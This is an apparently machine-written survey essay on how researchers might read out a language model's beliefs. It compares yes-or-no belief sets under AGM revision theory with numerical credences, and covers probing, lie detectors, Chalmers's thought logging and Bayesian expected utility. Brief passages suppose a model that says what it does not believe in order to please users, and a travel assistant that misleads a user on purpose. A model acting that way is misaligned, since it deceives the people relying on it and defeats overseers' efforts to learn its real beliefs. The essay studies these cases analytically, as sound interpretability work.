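# Reading out a language model's beliefs: yes-or-no belief sets or numerical credences

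## What it means to read out a model's beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that calculates which words are likely to come next in a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT place such a model inside a program that turns its predictions into conversation. These systems produce false sentences as fluently as true ones, so researchers have looked for ways to establish what a model believes without just accepting what it says. A dependable method would help explain why the models perform as well as they do and reveal when a model asserts something it internally treats as false. A read-out is any procedure that takes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text), answers or choices and returns what the model believes.

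Anyone who builds a read-out must choose what form its results take, and philosophers have worked out two candidates in detail. The first is outright belief, where an agent either holds a proposition true or does not. The propositions it holds true make up its belief set, and AGM theory, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out in 1985, describes how that set should change. The second is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability. The choice affects what a researcher measures and what counts as an error, and it can determine whether a model's beliefs look consistent.

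### From text to probabilities

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes step by step how a language model works. Given the fragment "The capital of Australia is", the software first splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token and its position. The embeddings then pass through a series of layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, a mechanism known as attention, and runs the result through a small neural network. Information only flows forward, so the numbers for "capital" can depend on "The" but not on "Australia". From the final numbers for the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Canberra" a high token probability and "banana" almost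 none. To write a longer text, the program picks a fairly probable token, adds it to the fragment and runs the model again.

The model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine how the model processes a text. Developers set them in two phases. In pre-training, they show the model the beginning of a passage and adjust the weights slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token, repeating this over a large part of the internet. In fine-tuning, people typically rate alternative answers to the same prompt, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Most users then interact with a model whose weights no longer change, though its activations are computed anew for every text.

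### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is the claim a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Sydney" express the same false proposition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpreting an AI system means finding its propositional attitudes, which are stances such as belief and desire that it takes towards propositions. The numerical counterpart of belief is credence, and that of desire is utility, which measures how much an agent wants an outcome.

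Researchers can already find out which concepts are active in a network, but Chalmers gives a reason to look for attitudes as well. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers who know the complete proposition still don't know the model's attitude to it. A model can represent that Sydney is the capital because it believes this, because it wants it to be true, or because a user has asked it to suppose so for a story.

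Chalmers also separates dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, even though she isn't thinking about it. In a neural network, such stored beliefs would be in the weights. An occurrent attitude, which he prefers to call a judgement, is active at a given moment and would be in the activations. Measuring activations can therefore at best capture the judgement a model makes while it processes one particular text, and a researcher who wants to infer a stored belief has to show that the judgement recurs across many texts. Chalmers suggests that a model whose verdict shifts with the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief on the matter.

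### What each read-out would return

Suppose two research groups test the same model on "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The group that wants a belief set can obtain three results: the set contains the proposition, it contains the negation, or it contains neither. Containing neither is suspension. For any competent current model one would expect the negation. The group that wants credences obtains a number, for instance 0.03, and with it a credence of 0.97 in the negation if the model is coherent. (The figures here are invented.)

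In this case the results agree. They differ for a weaker model whose training data often mentioned Sydney and Canberra together and which leans only slightly towards Canberra. Its credence in the proposition might be 0.30. The first group must either add the negation to the belief set, which makes the weaker model look just like the strong one, or record suspension, which makes it look like a model with no information. The credence distinguishes it from both. But we cannot tell from the credence alone whether the model holds a view on the question, which is what someone asking about its beliefs in the everyday sense wants to know.

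### Where the evidence comes from

Probing is the method that works most directly with a model's internals. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the model's activations, in this case whether a statement is true. They run statements with known truth values through the model and take the activations for the last token at a late layer, because only that token has received information from the whole sentence. The probe receives only these activations, not the sentence itself, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training moves this number towards 1 for true statements and towards 0 for false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann note that the number is meant as a subjective probability, yet probes are usually tested by how often they sort statements correctly into true and false. The same probe is therefore used for both credences and yes-or-no beliefs. It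 is doubtful that its output should count as the model's credence, because the training labels are all yes or no, and a middling value may only mean that the probe separates the two groups badly. Chalmers observes that probing suits belief-like attitudes but does not obviously extend to probabilities or goals.

Token probabilities are easier to obtain. One can ask the model whether Sydney is the capital of Australia and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. But these are probabilities of words, and they depend on phrasing and style as well as on what the model believes.

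A researcher can also read the model's written answer, which may be a flat statement or a stated probability such as "3 per cent". Levinstein and Herrmann warn against relying on it, because a model asked about its beliefs can give a reply that fits its training without inspecting any internal state. Finally, a researcher can look at the model's choices. Economists infer a person's credences from the bets she accepts, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) instead gives models decision problems, including screening patients for kidney disease, and judges an attribution of belief by whether it predicts what the model does in new circumstances.

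A model's written reasoning, token probabilities and activations are not yet reliable enough for any one of them to be used to check the others. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared lie detectors that use these sources and concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

### Thought logging

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious read-out, a *thought logging* system that would take the computational facts about an AI system, along with relevant facts about its environment, and produce a running list of its propositional attitudes. His sample log for a chess program has four entries: the goal of winning the game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. The goals are not given numbers. That may be adequate for chess, where a player either wins or does not. For a system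 that has to weigh speed against safety, the log would need graded goals as well to explain the system's actions.

A complete log of a system's beliefs is impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, the most significant attitudes, or those that match a query.

He finds a precedent for the format in the philosopher David Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974). Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl and must work out from these what he believes, desires and means. Each entry about Karl is that he believes or desires, "to degree *d*, at time *t*", the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context. In the running example, the entry would be that the model, while answering the question, believes to degree 0.03 the proposition that the English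 sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" expresses. Lewis sets the zero and the unit of the desire scale arbitrarily. His format has no separate entry for outright belief, so anyone who wants one has to derive it from the degrees or add it.

Lewis was asking a theoretical question about how the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes. He assumed that a correct interpretation must make Karl largely reasonable, an assumption central to interpretationism. Chalmers points out that interpreting a system in this way is more realistic with AI, because researchers have nearly full knowledge of the computation. But they still lack a reliable way to infer the attitudes from it.

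### Four standards for a belief

A probe that classifies statements perfectly might still be detecting something other than belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore set four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition more or less fully, and the better it meets them, the more reasonable it is to treat it as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether the representation labels statements true or false or assigns them levels of confidence.

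*Accuracy* applies to questions on which one would expect the model to be right. The reasoning is that true beliefs should help to explain the model's success. If beliefs are outright, many of those the read-out finds on such questions should be true. If they are credences, they should do well on a strictly proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts under which honesty is the best policy. The Brier score is the standard example. In the version Herrmann and Levinstein use, a forecaster who announces the number *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. With a real credence of *p*, her expected payment is

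*p*[1 − (1 − *x*)²] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *x*²) = 1 − *p* + *p*² − (*x* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *x* equals *p*. On the false proposition about Sydney, a credence of 0.03 earns 0.9991, one of 0.30 earns 0.91 and one of 0.50 earns 0.75. A count of true and false outright beliefs would not distinguish 0.03 from 0.30 if both led the model to believe the negation.

The test only works with settled facts, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2023 that probes that scored very well on plain statements did badly on statements containing negations.

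*Coherence* requires outright beliefs to be logically consistent, or near enough. A belief set with both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" fails. Credences have to obey the probability axioms, so 0.03 in the first sentence and 0.60 in the second would also fail. On either view, the read-out should return the same result for different wordings of one proposition and work for compound sentences. An advantage of coherence is that we can test for it without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent agent's credences in the two possibilities add up to 1. An agent with outright beliefs can suspend judgment on both and still believe that one of them holds. Herrmann and Levinstein caution that coherence is too weak on its own, since other properties, such as being widely believed,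 can have much the same structure.

*Uniformity* means that the same decoding method works across subjects, for cities as well as for arithmetic. This matters mainly for usefulness, because a probe that needs retraining on every topic cannot reveal beliefs where the truth is unknown. *Use* means that the model draws on the representation to produce its output. Researchers test this by altering the activations and checking how the output changes. If they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and a model that used to recommend an umbrella in the rain now recommends a newspaper, the representation was probably functioning as a belief.

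The four standards concern beliefs at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein mention conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for revising credences on new evidence, but they don't yet set any requirement for how beliefs should change because methods for measuring change are immature. This is a considerable gap for comparing belief sets with credences, since AGM theory is mainly about how belief sets change.

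Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a different difficulty in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. An agent may merely *accept* a proposition, treating it as good enough to act on without believing it. Like beliefs, acceptances guide output, appear across subjects and have to cohere to some extent. A representation could therefore pass most of the tests without being a belief, which is a good reason not to rely on probes alone. Friedman and Duede would tell the two apart by varying the practical stakes and the evidence, since acceptance shifts with the stakes, while belief should respond to evidence.

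### Whether a next-word predictor can believe anything

Some critics reject the idea of reading out a model's beliefs at all. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, wrote in an earlier paper that a "bare-bones" language model has no real knowledge because, fundamentally, it only predicts how a sequence of words will continue. By this reasoning, a model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" has only calculated which word tends to follow and has no view about Australia.

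Herrmann and Levinstein reply that one cannot infer how a system works just from what it was trained to do. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, yet humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps. A model might likewise keep track of which city is a country's capital because this improves its predictions across thousands of texts. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the objection. Chalmers adds that fine-tuning usually rewards true answers directly, though imperfectly. Herrmann and Levinstein's reply shows only that a model trained on prediction could have beliefs. Whether any model does is an empirical question, and they accept that the answer may be no.

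Shanahan (2024) clarifies in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he never meant to claim that such systems cannot have beliefs. His concern is with the appropriate use of the word, which he thinks applies most naturally to creatures that find things out by engaging with the world and change what they do and say as a result. A simple chatbot cannot go and check whether a pot is full. Systems that take in images, retrieve web pages or run code come closer to this, and robots come closer still. By this measure, the word "belief" fits a model that looks up Australia's capital and corrects its answer better than it fits one that only continues the sentence.

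Chalmers recommends a notion that can be used before this dispute is settled, the *generalized* propositional attitude, which does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70. A researcher who adopts this weaker notion still has to decide whether the model represents Sydney as the capital in a yes-or-no way or to some degree.

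## The case for outright beliefs and desires

People explain one another's behaviour by citing beliefs and desires, and they rarely need numbers. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. We do speak of being fairly sure of something, or of wanting one thing more than another, but the basic explanation works without degrees. It relies only on the principle that an agent does what would satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true.

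In 1984 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker used this principle to define belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply ideas of this kind to language models and point out that, on such a view, a model has both beliefs and desires or neither.

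Suppose a user wants to see Australia's parliament, and a travel assistant built on a language model books her a flight to Canberra. Presumably the assistant believes that parliament is in Canberra and wants to help. But the booking would also fit an assistant that believes parliament is in Sydney and wants to send her to the wrong city. One action is not enough to decide between these interpretations. If the assistant also books the right flights for users who want to see the Louvre or the Kremlin, the hostile interpretation becomes hard to maintain, because it would require the assistant to be wrong about every city in a way that happens to produce the right booking.

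### Dispositions and interpretation

Stalnaker's definition is a form of dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think, in certain ways. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a narrow version, which Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus defended, from a wide version that adds dispositions to have conscious experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel holds the wide version and considers a being with only some of the usual dispositions a borderline case of a believer.

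Schwitzgebel's approach gives outright belief a kind of gradation that has nothing to do with probability. Suppose an assistant answers "Canberra" whenever someone asks for Australia's capital, but sends people who want to visit parliament to Sydney. His approach suggests that the assistant is a borderline case of believing that Canberra is the capital. Recording this as a credence of 0.5 would be a mistake, because the assistant does not act as if the chances were even in either setting.

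Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, who hold a view called interpretationism, start instead from the person trying to make sense of a system. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, summarise interpretationism roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. Davidson thought that an interpreter must work out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time. He also limited his interpreter to evidence from behaviour, whereas Lewis allowed his to use every physical fact about Karl.

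Dennett answers the worry that interpretationism gives thermometers beliefs and desires by requiring that the attribution explain a system *better* than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Saying that a thermometer wants to display the temperature doesn't help explain its behaviour, but attributing such states to a language model can help a lot. Lederman and Mahowald discuss cases of novel reference, in which a model introduces a new name for a new thing. They think these cases are easier to explain by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to the model than by citing details of its implementation. They argue that someone who gives interpretationism at least some credence should therefore become more confident that language models have such states. The argument does not apply to someone who rejects interpretationism outright.

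Under both narrow dispositionalism and interpretationism, the evidence for a belief is publicly observable, and as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note, neither view requires any particular internal structure. A researcher who accepts either view should therefore study the assistant's bookings and answers across many situations, and use a probe only if it helps predict them. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role, which makes activations the natural place to look. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether language models have such states, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals but still have little behavioural evidence.

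### What the behaviour of language models shows

Some of that record comes from economic games. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues (2024), whose experiment Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, found that ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more as proposer if it had already played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein read this as a sign that models can use game theory when dealing with other agents. But it is weak evidence for stable desires, because the same shift could occur just because the earlier round is still in the text that the model continues.

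Coding agents provide better evidence. They break a task into parts, write and debug code across several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a function is broken, wants the tests to pass and intends to rewrite the function. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether it really has these attitudes, because the user's prompt supplies its goals, many agents begin each session without memories, and training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that no single set of desires explains.

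They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. If a slight change of wording makes a model act quite differently, it is hard to see its actions as means to one end. One possible response is to treat every session as a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Another is to look for a constant goal behind the changing outputs, such as pleasing the user, and to conclude that the model often says what it does not believe. If sessions are separate agents, a belief set describes only one conversation, so researchers cannot pool answers from several. If a constant goal explains the variation, they can pool answers, but those answers are no longer a reliable guide to what the model believes.

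In one type of system, beliefs and desires are almost literally a list of sentences. Park and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants each combine a language model with a text file that serves as memory. The program writes an agent's observations into the file as plain statements, and the language model uses them to plan the agent's day. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory contains a sentence to that effect, and desires something when its memory contains a sentence beginning "You desire that". One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. The goal connects these conversations, which would otherwise seem largely unrelated.

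Smallville shows that a system can do a good deal of planning with yes-or-no entries. The agents' memories have numerical scores, but these measure how important a memory is, not how likely it is to be true, and help the program select what the model reads next. The language model that does the planning still calculates probabilities for words, so Smallville does not establish that the whole system works without degrees of belief.

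### Why a read-out needs goals

Safety researchers need to know a system's goals as well as its beliefs. Chalmers points out that it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has the war as its goal. Goldstein and Levinstein remark that people who discuss AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with ours often assume that these systems have goals and a view of how to achieve them.

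Goals are harder to read out than beliefs. Chalmers notes that researchers would need independent information about a model's goals to train a probe for them. They can instead infer goals indirectly, using the principle that connects belief, desire and action. If researchers are confident that the travel assistant believes parliament is in Canberra, and it books a trip to Sydney, the booking is evidence that it wants something other than to get the user to parliament. Chalmers expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle even if their psychology is otherwise unlike ours, because it is plausibly part of what "belief" and "desire" mean.

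As with the thought log, a yes-or-no list of goals does not determine which goal prevails when two conflict. One could rank the goals or assign them utilities.

### Whether belief and desire are too crude

Patricia and Paul Churchland have argued that belief and desire are crude terms that keep much of the vagueness of ordinary language. A mature science might do without them, as it has done without other everyday categories. If this is right for people, it could be even more so for neural networks, which no one had in mind when the words acquired their meaning. Friedman and Duede similarly argue that current methods of matching internal features or circuits to folk-psychological categories are too fragile for the questions researchers want to answer, and that interpretability should start from behaviour.

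Chalmers accepts that the categories may need refining. He thinks researchers could engineer better ones over time, beginning with generalized attitudes such as "model" and "goal". These need not have sentence-like contents. A mouse's map of its surroundings, for example, can be right or wrong about where things are, although no sentence expresses exactly what the map represents. But he rejects the idea that we could do without representational notions altogether. In principle, one could predict everything a network does from its algorithm, but people would find such an explanation hard to follow, and it would leave out why the system acted as it did and what different systems with the same goal have in common.

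This reply supports representational notions in general rather than yes-or-no belief in particular. Chalmers allows that credences and utilities might explain action more scientifically than beliefs and desires do. Anyone who wants to keep outright belief has to show that it serves a purpose that credences do not. AGM theory is the most developed attempt to give outright belief precise rules.

### Belief sets and three ways to change them

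AGM theory deals with belief and has no counterpart for desire. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences *K* that contains all its own logical consequences, so *K* = Cn(*K*), where Cn(*X*) is the set of logical consequences of *X*.

Suppose that an agent believes "Tweety is a bird" and "birds here fly", where the latter means that every bird in the area flies. Its belief set then also contains "Tweety flies". If the agent learns that Tweety is yellow, on which it had no view, it can simply add the sentence and draw the consequences. AGM theorists call this *expansion*:

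*K* + *p* = Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}).

Now the agent learns that Tweety does not fly. Expansion would produce a set with both "Tweety flies" and "Tweety does not fly". In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the agent would end up believing every sentence in the language. It needs two further operations. *Contraction*, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and adds nothing. *Revision*, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and gives up enough of the old beliefs to stay consistent. The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion:

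*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*.

The agent first stops believing that Tweety flies and then adds the belief that he does not. The Harper identity conversely defines contraction in terms of revision, *K* ÷ *p* = (*K* ∗ ¬*p*) ∩ *K*. When the agent gives up *p*, it keeps only the beliefs it would still hold after learning that *p* is false.

In AGM theory, expansion is the only operation with a unique definition (Garapa, Fermé and Reis 2023, *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*). For contraction and revision, the theory sets conditions that any acceptable operation must meet.

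### The eight postulates for revision

1. *Closure*: *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*). The result is again a belief set, with all its consequences.
2. *Success*: *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p*. The agent believes what it has just learned.
3. *Inclusion*: *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p*. The agent adds nothing that does not follow from its old beliefs and the new one. On learning that Tweety is yellow, it may not also start to believe that he sings.
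4. *Vacuity*: if ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* + *p* ⊆ *K* ∗ *p*. Unless the agent believed the opposite, it gives nothing up. Inclusion and vacuity together make revision the same as expansion whenever there is no conflict.
5. *Consistency*: if *p* is consistent, so is *K* ∗ *p*.
6. *Extensionality*: if *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q*. Wording makes no difference.
7. *K* ∗ (*p* ∧ *q*) ⊆ (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q*.
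8. If ¬*q* ∉ *K* ∗ *p*, then (*K* ∗ *p*) + *q* ⊆ *K* ∗ (*p* ∧ *q*).

The two postulates on conjunctions require an agent to revise its beliefs consistently across related pieces of evidence. Suppose that if the agent learned that Tweety does not fly, it would still believe he is a bird and would have no view on his colour. Then if it learns that Tweety does not fly and is yellow, it must also still believe he is a bird. It may not switch to believing he is a bat, because his being yellow is compatible with everything it would have believed after learning only that he does not fly.

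None of these rules involves numbers, and a researcher could test many of them with yes-or-no questions. They also let an AGM agent learn the opposite of any belief it holds, and they require the resulting beliefs to be consistent as long as the new sentence is. By contrast, a Bayesian who conditions on an observation gives it probability 1 and cannot take it back later by conditioning on its negation.

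### Which belief to give up

Once the agent believes that Tweety does not fly, it cannot consistently keep both "Tweety is a bird" and "birds here fly". Neither the postulates nor logic alone determines which one to drop, so the agent needs an ordering to choose between them.

Imagine a vet who has examined Tweety and knows the local birds only from a brochure, and a warden who has watched the local birds for years and knows Tweety only from a colleague's remark. Both have exactly the same belief set. They differ in how surprising they would find the alternatives, with 0 for no surprise at all:

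| Possibility | Vet | Warden |
|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird, and birds here fly | 0 | 0 |
| Tweety is a bird, but not all birds here fly | 1 | 2 |
| Tweety is not a bird, and birds here fly | 2 | 1 |
| Tweety is not a bird, and not all birds here fly | 3 | 3 |

The top row is impossible once Tweety turns out not to fly. The vet and the warden then each move to the least surprising possibility left. The vet concludes that some birds here don't fly, and the warden that Tweety is not a bird. A third person who found the two middle rows equally surprising would believe that exactly one of the old beliefs was true and suspend judgement on which.

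Adam Grove proved in 1988 that a method of revising beliefs satisfies AGM theory's eight postulates exactly when it can be represented by a plausibility ordering of possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be). He arranged the worlds in nested spheres, with those that fit the agent's beliefs in the centre and less plausible ones further out. To revise by *p*, the agent takes the smallest sphere that contains any worlds where *p* is true and believes whatever holds in all of those worlds inside it. An agent that revises its beliefs as AGM theory requires therefore acts *as if* it ranked the possibilities, even if its beliefs are all yes or no.

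The ranking also determines contraction. Suppose the vet merely stops believing that Tweety flies. By the Harper identity, she keeps the beliefs that are true both in the top row and in the possibility she would move to if she learned that Tweety does not fly. She still believes that Tweety is a bird, and she also believes "if Tweety flies, then all birds here fly". The second belief follows from the AGM postulate of *recovery*, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*, under which giving up a belief and then adding it again restores everything. So if the vet later hears that Tweety does fly, she regains her belief that every bird in the area flies. This looks odd, because one flying bird would hardly justify that belief if she had not held it before.

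### Finite belief bases

A belief set closed under logical consequence is infinite, so a read-out could not list it in full, just as it could not produce a complete thought log. No finite system could store the set's sentences one by one either, and even working with a finite description takes a lot of computation. Almeida and Casals (2026) report in *From Doyle to AGM* that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so every known method takes impractically long in the worst cases. One can still read closure as describing an agent's commitments, but it would be unreasonable to deny that a language model has beliefs merely because it overlooks some of their consequences.

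The usual remedy is a belief base, a finite set of sentences from which the agent derives the rest. Almeida and Casals adapt an example from Fermé and Hansson in which someone believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú and that the two are compatriots. She infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal, then learns that it is in Brazil. If her base contains only the three original statements, she believed the inferred sentence only because it followed from them, and she has to choose which of the three to give up. A closed set also contains the inferred sentence and doesn't mark it as derived.

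A base can therefore record why the agent believes something, but this means its form matters. The two entries "Tweety is a bird" and "birds here fly" have the same consequences as the single entry "Tweety is a bird and birds here fly". But an agent that gives up whole entries can drop one of the two separate entries and keep the other, whereas dropping the single entry loses both beliefs. A researcher who reads out a base therefore has to find out how the model divides up its information, which is much harder than finding out whether it assents to a sentence.

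### When an agent should refuse what it hears

Under the success postulate, an agent must believe any new information, however implausible. Garapa and colleagues note that rational agents often reject information that contradicts their beliefs, or accept only part of it. They study an operation that sorts incoming sentences by credibility. If a sentence is highly credible, the agent revises its beliefs as usual. If it is somewhat credible, the agent gives up its belief in the opposite but does not adopt the new sentence. If it is not credible, nothing changes. If a stranger told the vet that Tweety does not fly, and she found this somewhat credible, she would suspend judgement on whether he flies and whether all birds here do, but still believe that he is a bird.

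The computer scientists Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that one can't assess a postulate before deciding what "learning" a sentence means. If it means that the agent has already come to accept the sentence, the success postulate holds trivially, but the theory leaves out the difficult step of deciding what to accept. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a 5-kilogram textbook and a 500-milligram novel from the tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She will probably not abandon her theory after one experiment.

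If instead learning a sentence means coming to *know* it through reliable observation, success is reasonable. But then an agent can never learn *p* and later learn ¬*p*, because one of them would be false. To handle unreliable instruments within this approach, Friedman and Halpern suggest separating the reading from the fact. The agent knows that the thermometer shows 30 degrees and may or may not conclude that it is 30 degrees.

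That separation suits language models well. When a user types "Tweety does not fly", the model can treat it as certain that the user typed those words, but this doesn't settle whether it should believe them. A researcher who tests revision by putting sentences in a prompt and counts every refusal to adopt them as irrational is assuming the success postulate in the form that is hardest to defend.

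### Why a belief set does not fix its own revision

Friedman and Halpern make a more fundamental criticism: the notation *K* ∗ *p* wrongly suggests that the old belief set and the new sentence together determine the new belief set. The vet and the warden started from the same set, learned the same sentence and rightly ended up with different beliefs. One can reply that each has her own revision operation, with her ranking built into it. But then the operation may not stay the same after she learns something, because learning can change the ranking.

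Evidence can change how someone would revise her beliefs even when her belief set stays the same. Suppose the warden examines Tweety and confirms that he is a bird. She already believed this, so by inclusion and vacuity her belief set must not change. But she now rules out the possibilities in which he is not a bird. If she then learns that he does not fly, she will give up her belief about the local birds, whereas before the examination she would have given up the belief that Tweety is a bird. A read-out that listed only her beliefs would be the same before and after the examination.

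The order in which an agent learns things raises a similar problem. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed that if a later piece of information contradicts an earlier one, the agent should end up with the beliefs it would have had if it had learned only the later one. Suppose Paul and Mary see a strange animal. Paul has no idea what it is, while Mary has worked out that it is either a bird or a bat. Someone tells both that it is a bird, and they now have the same belief set, because "it is a bird or a bat" follows from "it is a bird". An expert then corrects the report and tells them the animal is a mammal. By Darwiche and Pearl's rule, Mary should conclude that it is a bat, and Paul should conclude only that it is a mammal. No function of their current belief sets alone can give both answers. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann had pointed out that the rule conflicts with the AGM postulates,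 and Friedman and Halpern explain that the conflict disappears once the postulates apply to richer states, such as rankings, instead of belief sets.

Researchers have not agreed on how a ranking itself should change. Craig Boutilier's method moves the most plausible worlds that fit the new information to the front and leaves the rest in place. Darwiche and Pearl found a case where this goes wrong. In their example, we see an animal that appears to be a bird, and then notice that it is red. When an expert tells us that it is a mammal, Boutilier's method makes us also give up the belief that it is red, although the correction had nothing to do with colour. Under Freund and Lehmann's proposal, the agent discards all its earlier beliefs after any contradiction, which they admit is severe.

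Darwiche and Pearl instead use Wolfgang Spohn's numerical ranking of possibilities. The *firmness* of a belief is the rank of the least surprising possibility in which the belief is false. In the table, the warden believes with firmness 1 that Tweety is a bird and with firmness 2 that birds here fly. When the agent learns something new, the possibilities that fit it shift as one block and the rest shift as another. The order within each block stays the same, so the red mammal stays red. The method requires specifying how firmly the agent should hold the new belief. Darwiche and Pearl choose the lowest value, 1, but Friedman and Halpern find no good reason for that or any other choice.

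### What a qualitative read-out has to record

Even someone who rejects credences thus needs more than a list of the sentences a model believes. To predict how the model will respond to new information, they also need to know which beliefs it would keep in a conflict. A full ranking is not feasible, since twenty independent sentences already allow more than a million combinations. Almeida and Casals add that AGM theory gives little guidance on where an ordering should come from. A researcher would have to test particular conflicts, for example by asking a model to suppose that Tweety does not fly and then asking whether he is a bird.

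The answers are conditionals of the form "if the model learned *p*, it would believe *q*". It is safer to store them separately, as facts about the agent, than to add them to the belief set as further sentences. In the warden's case, adding them would violate the AGM postulates. Before her examination she would have accepted "if I learn that Tweety does not fly, I will conclude that he is not a bird". Afterwards she would reject it, although she has only confirmed something she already believed, and the postulates do not allow her belief set to change in that case.

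The read-out should also include what the model treats as evidence and how much it trusts each source. Otherwise, a researcher who sees the model keep an old belief cannot tell whether it holds that belief firmly or distrusts the user. To help predict actions, the read-out must also list the model's goals and indicate which take priority.

These additions introduce degrees into the qualitative view, since firmness is measured in numbers and even an ordering without numbers makes some beliefs stronger than others. But the warden's ranks only describe which beliefs she would give up and in what order. We cannot infer from them what odds she would accept on Tweety being a bird, or whether she would pay for a second examination before acting on that belief.

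## The case for credences

Suppose the warden wants to treat Tweety for parasites with a drug that is safe for birds but harmful to other animals. If she gives him the drug and he is not a bird, treating the harm will cost her $500. A second examination would establish whether he is a bird and would cost $10. With a credence of 0.95 that Tweety is a bird, she expects to lose 0.05 × $500 = $25 by skipping the examination, so she should pay for the examination. With a credence of 0.99, she expects to lose only $5, so she should give him the drug without it. In both cases she would say that Tweety is a bird, and a list of her outright beliefs would contain the same entry.

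Bayesians take credences to be the basic form of belief, and they find differences in confidence everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that she is alive, is fairly confident that she will still be alive at her next conference, and is less confident that her talk there will go well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* defines a person's degree of belief in a proposition as a measure of how willing she is to act on it to satisfy her preferences.

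Preferences also come in degrees, and utilities measure them. To evaluate an action *a*, a Bayesian multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the credence in the state of the world that would produce it, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ *cr*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*).

Here *cr*(*s*) is the credence in state *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of doing *a* in that state. The best action is the one with the highest total, which is called its expected utility. The warden's calculation treated dollars as utilities. If she is short of money, losing $500 may be 150 times as bad for her as losing $10. She should then pay for the examination even at a credence of 0.99, because if losing $10 counts as a loss of 1, skipping the examination has an expected loss of 0.01 × 150 = 1.5. From a ranking of her goals, we could learn that she would rather keep $500 than $10, but not whether a 1 per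 cent risk of losing $500 is worse for her than a certain loss of $10.

### The probability axioms

Bayesians hold that a rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability, a view they call *probabilism*. For any propositions *A* and *B*:

1. *Non-negativity*: *cr*(*A*) ≥ 0.
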